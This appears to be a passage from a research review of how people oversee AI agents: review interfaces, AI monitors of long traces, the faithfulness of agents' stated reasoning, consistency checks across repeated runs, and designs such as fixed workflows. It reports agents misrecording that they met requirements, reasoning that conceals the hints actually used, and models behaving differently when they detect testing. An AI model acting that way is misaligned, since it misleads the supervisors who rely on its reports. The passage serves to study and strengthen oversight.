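The new interface also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the standard interface (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). They were slightly less confident when they caught a wrong answer, averaging 4.2.

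The ticks may be partly to blame, as the researchers suggest. They made the agent's claims easier to read but were based on its own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

### Taking reviewers to the evidence

HANSEL shows reviewers the web pages that the agent's answer depended on. A language model selects the pages, and the software reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. In one run, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead. With HANSEL, a reviewer can see the wrong location and correct it on the same page, without restarting the search.

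Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check eight answers each, four of them with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that gave the answer, source links and a list of the agent's steps. Half of the eight answers were wrong, and people had to supply the right answer, which is harder than noticing an error.

People took 22% less time with HANSEL than with the ordinary interface on tasks they got right, averaging 130 seconds instead of 168. They also rated the work as less effortful. When the agent was wrong, they supplied the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. This is better evidence of a time saving than the Magentic-UI study provides.

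HANSEL also raised confidence, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some people only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted the answer. In a separate test, the evidence the software selected left out 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and a reviewer may not realise that a page is missing.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for people who run several agents for hours at a time. The interface divides each trace into views such as an activity feed, a timeline and a record of commands. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, using either this interface or an existing dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and reported less mental effort with AgentGUI. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. One person's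 score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap; without it, the dashboard average would have been about 84%.

But these people were looking up facts, such as how long the agent had spent on a step or which files it had produced, and the researchers told them where to look. A supervisor searching for an unknown error doesn't have a list of questions to answer. AgentGUI helps people find a particular step in a trace faster, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps them work out which step to look for.

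### Monitors for very long traces

Another approach is to have an AI model read the trace first and tell the user which decisions to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors on three sets of 100 software-engineering examples.

- In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation, and the monitor had to find what the documentation no longer covered.
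- In another, they changed how a program behaved without making its existing tests fail, and the monitor had to find the changes.
- The last set came from real conversations between users and coding agents. The researchers cut each conversation off just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

The conversations averaged about 54,000 tokens. At five tokens per second, a person would need three hours to read one.

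The researchers also built an "evidence graph" to help the monitors. It uses fixed rules, not an AI model, to group each of the agent's actions with the request that prompted it and the response that followed. Every entry refers to the original text, so a monitor or a person can check the entry against it.

On the real conversations, monitors that read the original trace pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of cases, depending on the model. With the graph, this rose to 37–61%, and all eight models improved. For three of the models, the average without the graph fell from 67% on the shortest third of conversations to 42% on the longest third, where the graph added 11 percentage points.

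Sun and colleagues also tried the graph in five research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, data reserved for testing had leaked into training and made the results look better than they were. Codex told the user about the leak only when it had the review system.

These experiments measured what the monitors found but did not measure how much human attention they saved. Even the best monitor missed all of the relevant evidence in 39% of the real conversations, so a supervisor who read only what it flagged would overlook many of the decisions that mattered.

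### Why a sensible process is persuasive

In the second Magentic-UI study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Some people in the third study gave the same reason for accepting wrong answers.

A sensible process is only weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, although a strange one is a good reason to doubt it. Suppose an agent's process looks sensible in 90% of the runs where it is right and 80% of the runs where it is wrong. If half its answers are right, a sensible process raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 53%. An agent can choose the right steps and still make a mistake within one of them that a flowchart wouldn't show, such as misreading the price on the correct page.

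Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer. They asked 125 people to judge an AI model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups saw a different kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
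|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the traces helped somewhat. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted more of both, which fits that conclusion better. Seeing arguments for and against helped most, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

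People were also poor judges of which explanations were informative. They were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They were least likely to say this about the actual reasoning. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

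*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Omissions in the reasoning barely changed their trust. This is a serious problem for anyone reviewing the refund agent, because a trace in which the agent never asks the customer to confirm may read as smoothly as one in which it does.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

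An agent's explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. Researchers can test this by slipping a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

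*Position* (2026) describes another test, which is to change the factor presented as decisive in the model's explanation. Suppose the refund agent's stated reason for refusing a return is that the order hadn't arrived. If the agent still refuses when the order's status changes to "delivered", the stated reason wasn't the whole explanation. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a supervisor can't assume that explanations reliable on one kind of task will be reliable on another.

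Readers can also misunderstand how a model used its reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed sentences from models' reasoning one at a time to see which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four options. People were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right about 40% of the time.

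In one example, the model was calculating how far a runner sprints in a week. The sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the sentence that gave the distance. But without that remark, the model only began its next sentence differently. The problems were easy enough that the models got them all right. The experiment shows that people can't trace the influence of individual sentences, but they may still be able to tell what led to a final answer.

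A supervisor can check an agent's account of its actions more easily than its account of its reasons. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes an agent misdescribing what it did from an agent giving reasoning that doesn't match the computation behind its answer. If the refund agent writes that the customer agreed, the manager can look for the customer's message, but no message in the conversation can confirm the agent's reason for refusing a refund.

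A trace that accurately states what an agent will do can still contain reasoning errors. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. A reviewer who only checked that the agent had done what it said would miss those errors. The researchers also found that the measured mismatch between words and actions could vary tenfold depending on how they extracted the stated decision, so a single figure for how often agents contradict themselves may not be very informative.

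### Less time or lower monitoring cost

The new Magentic-UI interface reduced monitoring effort by about 5%, and HANSEL reduced it by about a fifth. Catch rates stayed about the same, though both studies were too small to rule out a modest drop. The reductions were also measured at a low standard of checking, since people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with the new Magentic-UI interface and failed to correct 9 of 28 with HANSEL.

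A shop that wanted to catch 90% of errors would gain more from an interface that helped reviewers notice them than from the time saved per review. If each reviewer catches 54% of errors and they miss errors independently, the shop needs three reviewers per answer. That takes 11 minutes at 221 seconds each, compared with just under 12 minutes at the old 233 seconds. If a better interface raised each reviewer's catch rate to 70% without saving any more time, two reviewers would be enough, and they would take about seven and a half minutes in total. Reviewers would probably miss many of the same errors, though, so the shop would need more reviewers in both cases.

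The participants in these experiments knew that their job was to judge the answers. At work, a supervisor decides when to stop checking, and one who feels more confident will probably stop sooner. An interface that raises confidence without revealing more errors could therefore save more time at work than in an experiment, but lead supervisors to miss more mistakes.

The safest way to reduce review time is probably to show reviewers evidence that the agent didn't write. For each refund, the shop's software could display the customer's "yes", the original payment method and the card that received the money. The manager could compare them in a few seconds without reading the agent's explanation.

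## What consistent behaviour reveals about errors, and what it hides

A trace shows a supervisor what an agent did on one run. Running the agent several times on the same task and comparing the results provides a different kind of evidence and takes computing time instead of reading time. Agents whose results vary between runs are wrong more often. Consistent results are less informative, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

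### Agents that vary are wrong more often

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents built on four models 200 questions that required combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The agents could search for titles, open an article or give an answer. Each agent tried every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each agent took over its ten runs at a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least, with an average of 2.3 sequences, and Llama 3.1 70B varied most, with 4.2. When an agent took at most two different sequences, it answered correctly 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. When it took four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time.

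Hard questions explain part of this gap, since they make an agent both less consistent and more likely to fail. Mehta looked separately at questions that the models nearly always got right. On these, the gap shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama, and it disappeared for Claude.

A supervisor deciding which answers to check doesn't need to know why variation and errors occur together, because inconsistent behaviour on a question is reason enough to check the answer. The cause matters more to a developer. If hard questions produce both the variation and the errors, removing the variation won't make the questions easier.

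Agreement between runs was also a better indicator of whether an answer was right than the agent's own confidence. On 100 of the questions, Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence after each run. Agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### Sending disagreements to a person

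One way to use this signal is to run the agent three times on each question, accept the answer if all three runs match, and otherwise send the question to a person. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, the accepted answers were right 87–88% of the time and covered 54–62% of the questions.

Claude's three answers matched on 62 of every 100 questions, so a person would review the other 38 or so. A single run of Claude made 18 or 19 errors per 100 questions. About 11 of these would be among the reviewed answers, and seven or eight would pass unread. A reviewer who never missed an error would therefore catch 59%. To catch the same share by reading answers at random, the reviewer would have to read 59 of every 100, so reviewing only the questions where Claude's answers differed saves about a third of the work.

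Running the agent three times also triples the computing cost. Mehta estimates that three runs cost 3 to 15 cents per question, so the two extra runs would cost between 10 and 50 cents for each review they save. That is cheap compared with several minutes of a person's time, but an agent that works for hours would cost much more to run three times.

The same calculation for all four models, per 100 questions, gives:

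| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to a person | 38 | 45 | 46 | 35 |
| Errors that pass unread | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 17.2 |
| Share of errors sent to a person | 59% | 68% | 74% | 38% |

Llama was the least consistent model, and the filter caught the largest share of its errors. Llama made about eight more errors per 100 questions than Claude, but the filter missed slightly fewer of Llama's errors than of Claude's. For Gemini, the filter was hardly better at finding errors than reading 35 randomly chosen answers.

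A stricter filter doesn't help much. If Claude had to give five matching answers instead of three, the person would get another six or seven questions, and Claude would have been wrong on only about one of them.

Some correct answers were counted as errors because the scoring compared their text with the official answers. For example, it marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong when the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". According to one person's check, such mismatches accounted for about 30% of the hard questions on which an agent had seemed consistently wrong.

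Repeating a run is also harder when the agent changes something. Three runs of the refund agent could start three returns, and the customer would have to confirm the same details three times. A shop could have the agent stop just before the refund, repeat only the final decision on a copy of the database, and compare the three proposed refunds. But all three would share any mistake the agent had already made in the conversation.

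### Which differences matter

Only some of the differences between two runs of a task are warning signs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times on each of 19 simulated office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and emailing them about a change of time.

Yagubyan scored how similar the runs were in their choice and order of tools, using the same kind of edit-distance score as Rabanser and colleagues. The agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when the score was at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time when it was lower.

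The arguments, which are the details an agent fills in when it uses a tool, varied more between runs than the choice of tools did. But this variation had no significant relationship with success. An agent might search for "Alice" on one run and "alice" on another, or word an email differently, and still complete the task.

A supervisor still needs to check the arguments. The similarity score gives equal weight to the wording of an email and the address it goes to. The refund agent's arguments include the card number, and wrong details in tool calls were a common cause of failure in the tests by Yao and colleagues. A manager comparing three proposed refunds should check that the card, item and amount match, and ignore how the agent phrased its message.

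The experiment was small, and Yagubyan didn't separate the effect of consistency from the effect of difficulty, as Mehta did.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggested comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. This check would be easy, but Mehta's results give little reason to rely on it. Agreement at the second step predicted failure about as well as guessing (0.49 to 0.60), while measures over complete runs did better (0.62 to 0.78).

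### Errors that repeat

The main weakness of all these checks is that agents repeat many of their errors. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it took at most two routes across runs, compared with 25% of Llama's. Taking the most common of three answers improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong step tended to lead every run to the same wrong answer.

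To see how much this can matter, compare the erratic refund agent, which has a 10% chance of failing on any refund, with the steady one, which always fails on the same tenth. Suppose a shop runs each agent three times per refund and reviews only the disagreements:

- **The erratic agent** disagrees with itself on 27 refunds in 100. Reviewing those exposes 99% of its errors, because it gets the same refund wrong three times in a row only once in a thousand.
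- **The steady agent** never disagrees with itself, so the manager reviews nothing and catches nothing.

The manager can still find the steady agent's errors easily if nearly all of them are on gift-card refunds. If the errors have nothing visible in common, catching nine of the ten takes about 90 reviews, more than three times the 27 that expose nearly all of the erratic agent's errors.

Real agents fall somewhere between these two. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared the actions in repeated runs of customer-service tasks. Failed runs were much less alike than successful ones, but they weren't random. On one measure of similarity, pairs of failed runs scored 0.40 and pairs of successful runs scored 0.95.

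Coding agents can fail consistently. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 software bugs five times each. On 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix on all five runs, and every fix failed the project's tests. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent had finished would have missed all of these failures.

Mehta argues that the agent misread these bugs in the same way each time, because its failed fixes for one bug resembled each other far more than they resembled fixes for other bugs. But any two attempts at the same bug will tend to edit the same code, which weakens this evidence. GPT-5's failed fixes for the same bug shared only about 36% of their code tokens, so a person comparing them might still have noticed differences.

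Making an agent more consistent can remove the disagreement between runs that would have exposed its errors. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) told an agent using Llama 3.1 70B to commit to a strategy partway through each run before continuing. The number of steps varied 28% less from run to run than when they inserted neutral text of the same length.

The instruction didn't make the agent more accurate. The agent answered 90.8% of questions correctly with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither. Compared with the unmodified agent, the instruction reduced variation by only 15%, and that reduction could be due to chance. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction generally, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

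### Asking a different model

When an agent keeps making the same mistake, a different model may not make it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model failed this way.

In the same study, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many errors that they repeated every time. As models improve, comparing repeated runs may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

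Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated models' errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies at random. The random part grew as the models spent longer reasoning or acting. Comparing runs may therefore reveal more about an agent that takes 50 steps than about one that answers a short question, although repeating the longer task also costs more.

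### Results from newer models

The models in Mehta's and Yagubyan's experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *IRIS*, Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report a similar test with nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their system automates materials science calculations. When one of its automatic checks fails, a language model can choose a repair from a list or stop and hand the problem to a person.

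The researchers gave each of nine models 53 such failures, ten times each. The models were very consistent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave its most common answer in 98% of repeats on average. It chose the best option 87% of the time, and most of its other choices were safe ones, where it stopped although a repair would have worked. Only 1.9% of its choices were harmful. Across the nine models, the harmful share ranged from 1.7% to 16%.

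Manna and colleagues then required the repeats to agree before the system acted. This sent more cases to a person but hardly reduced the share of harmful repairs, because the models repeatedly selected the same wrong repairs.

Nearly all the harm came from 11 cases in which no repair on the list would work and the right choice was to stop. In one of them, the nine models picked the same wrong repair in 89 of 90 decisions, so asking a different model would not have helped. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) likewise cites an audit that found confident errors recurring in models from different companies.

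The models agreed because they had all read the same misleading sentence in their instructions, which described a failure in a way that suggested the wrong repair. When the researchers added three clarifying sentences, the rate of harmful choices in the 11 cases fell from 25.6% to 0.6%. They wrote those sentences after seeing the errors and tested them on the same cases, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

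Errors with a fixed cause can therefore be easy to correct once someone finds them. The researchers could find them because they knew the right answer to all 53 cases, but a supervisor at work usually doesn't. Choosing from a list is also a single decision, and agents probably repeat single decisions more reliably than long sequences of actions.

### What a clean record shows

Most supervisors won't run every task several times. They are more likely to trust an agent because it has done many different tasks without a problem, but that record is weaker evidence than it seems.

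Suppose a manager checks 300 refunds and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, the chance that 300 in a row are correct is about 5%. A manager who has checked 300 refunds and found no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out any lower rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, 300 refunds in a row would be correct 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, 74%. In a shop that handles a thousand refunds a day, a 1% error rate means about ten bad refunds a day.

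After *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 correct refunds with no failures. At six minutes per review, checking them would take 300 hours, so a manager would have to spend a lot of time confirming that an agent is good enough to leave alone.

The bound also depends on the manager noticing every error. In the Magentic-UI experiment, reviewers identified only 54% of wrong answers. If the manager did no better, 300 apparently correct refunds would show only that the error rate is below about 1.8%.

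The bound applies to the mix of refunds the manager checked, not to each kind. If 60 of the 300 were gift-card refunds, the bound for those is about 5%. If only three involved an expired card, the agent could be getting most refunds of that kind wrong.

The more consistent an agent is, the less its developer learns from repeating a test. If a developer tests an agent ten times on each of 30 tasks and it never fails, that makes 300 successes. But if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, those successes give no more evidence than running each task once, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 10%.

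### When conditions change

All these bounds assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that even rewording a task made some agents less accurate. Vague requests also make agents less consistent. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of the tools they used fell from 0.89 on clear tasks to 0.79 on ambiguous ones, and the similarity of their tool arguments from 0.72 to 0.52.

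*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently on a single task and still lack a coherent strategy across different tasks. A manager who has watched an agent handle returns may therefore have learned little about how it handles exchanges.

Some models behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, so good results in tests may not carry over to real use.

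### Updates that move the errors

A developer's update can also make an agent more accurate while making its errors harder for a supervisor to catch. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. An update then raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know to look for them.

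They tested this with the factory game, in which players had to learn when Marvin, the AI system, was wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin's remaining errors were all on objects it had got wrong before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

Players did better after the first kind of update. After the second kind, they had a more accurate Marvin but did worse than players whose Marvin never changed, because they had to learn a new error pattern.

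To measure this problem, Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as

cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

An update that introduces no new errors has a compatibility score of 1. Simple models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans were first trained on 200 examples and then retrained on 5,000. Retraining improved their predictions, but the updates scored only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is an unusually large change, so most updates probably disrupt less.

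Even an update with a high compatibility score can let more errors past a supervisor. Suppose the refund agent makes ten errors in every 100 refunds, and the manager catches nine of them by reading the 20 gift-card conversations. An update fixes all ten errors but introduces five new ones, all on ordinary card refunds. The compatibility score is 85/90, or 0.94, and the agent makes half as many errors. But the manager still reads only the 20 gift-card conversations and misses all five new errors, so the number of bad refunds that get through rises from one to five.

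Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors. The usual training objective penalises every mistake equally, whether or not the old version made it too. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + *λ* × penalty for new errors

A larger *λ* makes the update more compatible. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but increasing compatibility further made the predictions noticeably worse.

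A shop that buys its model from another company can't change how that company trains it, but it can run the old and new versions on copies of past refunds and read the cases where they differ. In the example, the versions would differ on 15 refunds out of 100, the ten that the update fixed and the five that it broke. By reading those 15 before relying on the old pattern again, the manager would find that the errors had moved. The comparison wouldn't show mistakes that both versions made, though.

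## Ways to make an agent more predictable

Developers can make agents more predictable in several ways, and most teams do it without changing the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in real use and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in production or on trial. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models with no extra training and got dependable behaviour mainly from the instructions and the ordinary software around the model.

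### Clearer instructions

When an instruction leaves something open, the agent may decide it differently on each run. Suppose the shop's only instruction about damaged goods is to treat customers fairly. The refund agent may pay for a scratched water bottle on one run and refuse on the next. If the instruction is to refund any damaged item within 30 days of delivery, the agent should make the same decision on both runs. The manager can also check that decision faster, because comparing two dates takes less thought than deciding what was fair.

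There is some evidence that clearer instructions make agents more predictable. Agents in Yagubyan's tests chose more similar tools when the task was clear, and Manna and colleagues prevented most of one group of harmful repairs by clarifying their instructions. But the original wording had caused those repairs, so instructions can also make an agent repeat the same mistake every time.

Writing good instructions takes human attention too. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, people wrote the instructions for 79% of deployed agents, often with a language model's help. Software tuned the instructions for only 9%. Just over half of the agents had instructions shorter than 500 tokens, but some had more than 10,000, typically because they served outside customers and needed many safeguards.

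If a manager spends two hours writing clearer instructions and each review then takes 30 seconds less, the manager recovers the time after 240 reviews. Switching to a new model can erase the gain, because developers adjust their instructions to how their current model behaves. One team had to keep old models running because newer ones broke its agent.

### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, ordinary code chooses the steps, and the model only carries out some of them. For a refund, code could look up the customer, fetch the order and stop if the order hasn't arrived. The model would then read the customer's message and identify the item to refund. Code would show the customer the details, wait for them to press "yes", and send the money to the original card. The agent could no longer skip the confirmation or enter the wrong card.

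Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used workflows of this kind. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It handles each step by itself but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

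A workflow always runs the steps chosen by code in the same order. It also confines the model's errors to fewer steps, so the manager can learn where to look for them. Suppose an unrestricted refund agent makes ten errors in every 100 refunds, and a workflow prevents four of them. The other six all occur when the model picks the item. To catch 90% of these, the manager still has to check about 90 refunds, but only has to compare the customer's message with the item in each one. If that takes 30 seconds instead of six minutes, the total checking time falls from 540 minutes to 45.

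Requests that don't fit the workflow reduce the saving. If ten in every hundred customers want something unusual, such as a refund split between two cards, and each request takes a person ten minutes, the shop spends another 100 minutes on them.

Pan and colleagues didn't measure how long supervisors spent on each kind of agent, so their work can't confirm a saving of this size. They also studied only agents that had reached users. Teams with simple tasks may be more likely both to choose a workflow and to succeed, so the popularity of workflows among these agents doesn't prove that workflows made them reliable.

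### Limits on how far an agent goes alone

In the same survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams interviewed gave three reasons for setting limits: hard problems, variation in how the model planned, and the time long runs took.

Limiting the number of steps an agent takes before it stops for review keeps an early mistake from spoiling a lot of later work. An agent with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has about a 10% chance of making at least one within ten steps and a 33% chance within 40. If it stops every ten steps, the supervisor can correct a mistake before the agent builds much on it, and knows roughly where to look.

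Limiting how many steps an agent can take between reviews doesn't make each step less erratic, and it may use more attention than it saves. With a limit of ten steps, a 40-step task needs four reviews instead of one. Even if the total reading time stays the same, the supervisor has to recall the task at each review, and the agent has to wait. The limit saves attention only if catching mistakes early avoids enough rework.

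Limiting what an agent can change is more promising. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports for engineers but can't change anything. Its supervisors don't need to check for damaging changes, however erratically it behaves, but they still have to judge whether its reports are right.

The survey ran from July to October 2025, and the researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks, so the exact percentages may not hold for agents in general. Some agents now run for hours, as Lopopolo's team's agents did, but the average instruction to Claude Code still led to only a short run.

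### Plans approved in advance

An agent can also write a plan and wait for approval before it acts. If it keeps to the plan, the supervisor knows the goal and the steps in advance, so each action is easier to predict and interpret. Approving the plan could also replace a series of permission prompts.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an agent that first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study used 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment, to analyse how people's involvement in each stage affected their trust and the results.

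The agents could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely seemed plausible, so involving users in planning doesn't reliably produce well-placed trust. The study's findings on trust and performance don't show whether approving a plan took less time than reviewing the finished work.

Part of the difficulty is that a plan contains no evidence about what will happen when the agent carries it out. In the aquarium task, a plan to "find the child's ticket price and multiply by four visits" would look the same whether the agent later found the price or estimated it. A reader can tell from the plan that the agent has misunderstood the task, for instance if it plans for three visits, but not that it will make a mistake while carrying out the plan.

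People seem to read plans more critically than permission prompts, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often. But after approving a plan, supervisors may assume that the agent followed it, as several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. Software could check this instead. If the approved plan lists one return, for one item, to one card, code can block any other action. The plan then works like a fixed workflow for a single task.

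### Training with a consistency reward

Developers can also train the model itself to vary less. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, reward an agent for reaching points in a task from which its runs tend to agree. Recursive semantic divergence, or RSD, is their measure of how much two runs will disagree from a given point onwards. The method has five steps:

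1. The researchers run an agent many times on the same tasks. For airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, they collected 30 runs of each of 13 tasks.
2. They pair up runs of the same task and compare the first action in each, then the second, and so on. A language model, GPT-4.1, scores each pair 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if neither is clear.
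3. They add up the scores, giving less weight to later actions.
4. They train a small neural network to predict this total from the conversation so far, so that they don't have to repeat a run to get a score.
5. They train the agent, using the predicted total with a minus sign as its reward. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

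If *d*₀ is the score for the first pair of actions, *d*₁ for the second and so on, the total disagreement between two runs is

*d*₀ + 0.8*d*₁ + 0.8²*d*₂ + …

and RSD is the average of this total over pairs of runs. It can't exceed 5. The network learns to predict it by looking three actions ahead. At each point in a run, its target is the weighted disagreement over the next three actions, plus 0.8³ times its own prediction for everything after that.

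In one example from the paper, an agent books a hotel and then a flight on one run, and books them in the opposite order on another. Both runs end with the same confirmation. The actions in each of the first two pairs contradict each other and those in the last pair match, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, although both customers get the same trip. RSD therefore penalises harmless changes of order, as the order score used by Rabanser and colleagues does.

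A low RSD limits how much an agent can vary. Two actions that aren't equivalent score at least 0.5, so if RSD is 0.1, two runs can choose non-equivalent next actions at most 20% of the time. The agent must then choose its most common kind of action at least 80% of the time. This assumes that GPT-4.1 compares actions correctly. Its judgments matched a manual check on 29 of 30 sampled pairs.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent is right, so an agent that always gave the same useless reply would score perfectly. The researchers think their agents avoided this because they could already do part of the tasks before training, and training changed them only gradually.

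They tested the method on four small models from the Qwen family, using τ²-bench and ToolSandbox, a set of general tasks such as managing a calendar. They report variation as the standard deviation of an agent's score across eight runs, divided by its average score. The score is higher when the agent completes more of the task and does so more quickly. The table also gives the average share of the task the agent completed by the end.

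| Benchmark and model | Variation before → after | Share completed before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 → 0.44 | 29% → 36% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.28 | 56% → 56% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 → 0.66 | 41% → 45% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 → 0.74 | 50% → 52% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.32 → 0.91 | 24% → 33% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 → 0.89 | 31% → 35% |
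| τ²-bench, Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.44 → 0.36 | 71% → 77% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.48 → 0.43 | 69% → 72% |

Variation fell in seven of the eight settings, and the share of tasks completed rose in all eight, though in one by only half a percentage point. This is encouraging because it means the agents didn't become more consistent by failing more often.

However, the figures for variation overstate the improvement in consistency. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average score, so an agent whose scores improve will look more consistent even if they are as spread out as before. For the smallest model on τ²-bench, variation fell by 31% while the average score rose from 0.200 to 0.274. Multiplying variation by the average score gives a standard deviation of about 0.26 before training and 0.25 after, a drop of about 6%. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers calculated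 variation separately for each task. The same calculation for this model on ToolSandbox gives a drop of about 39%, so most of the improvement there came from a smaller spread in scores.

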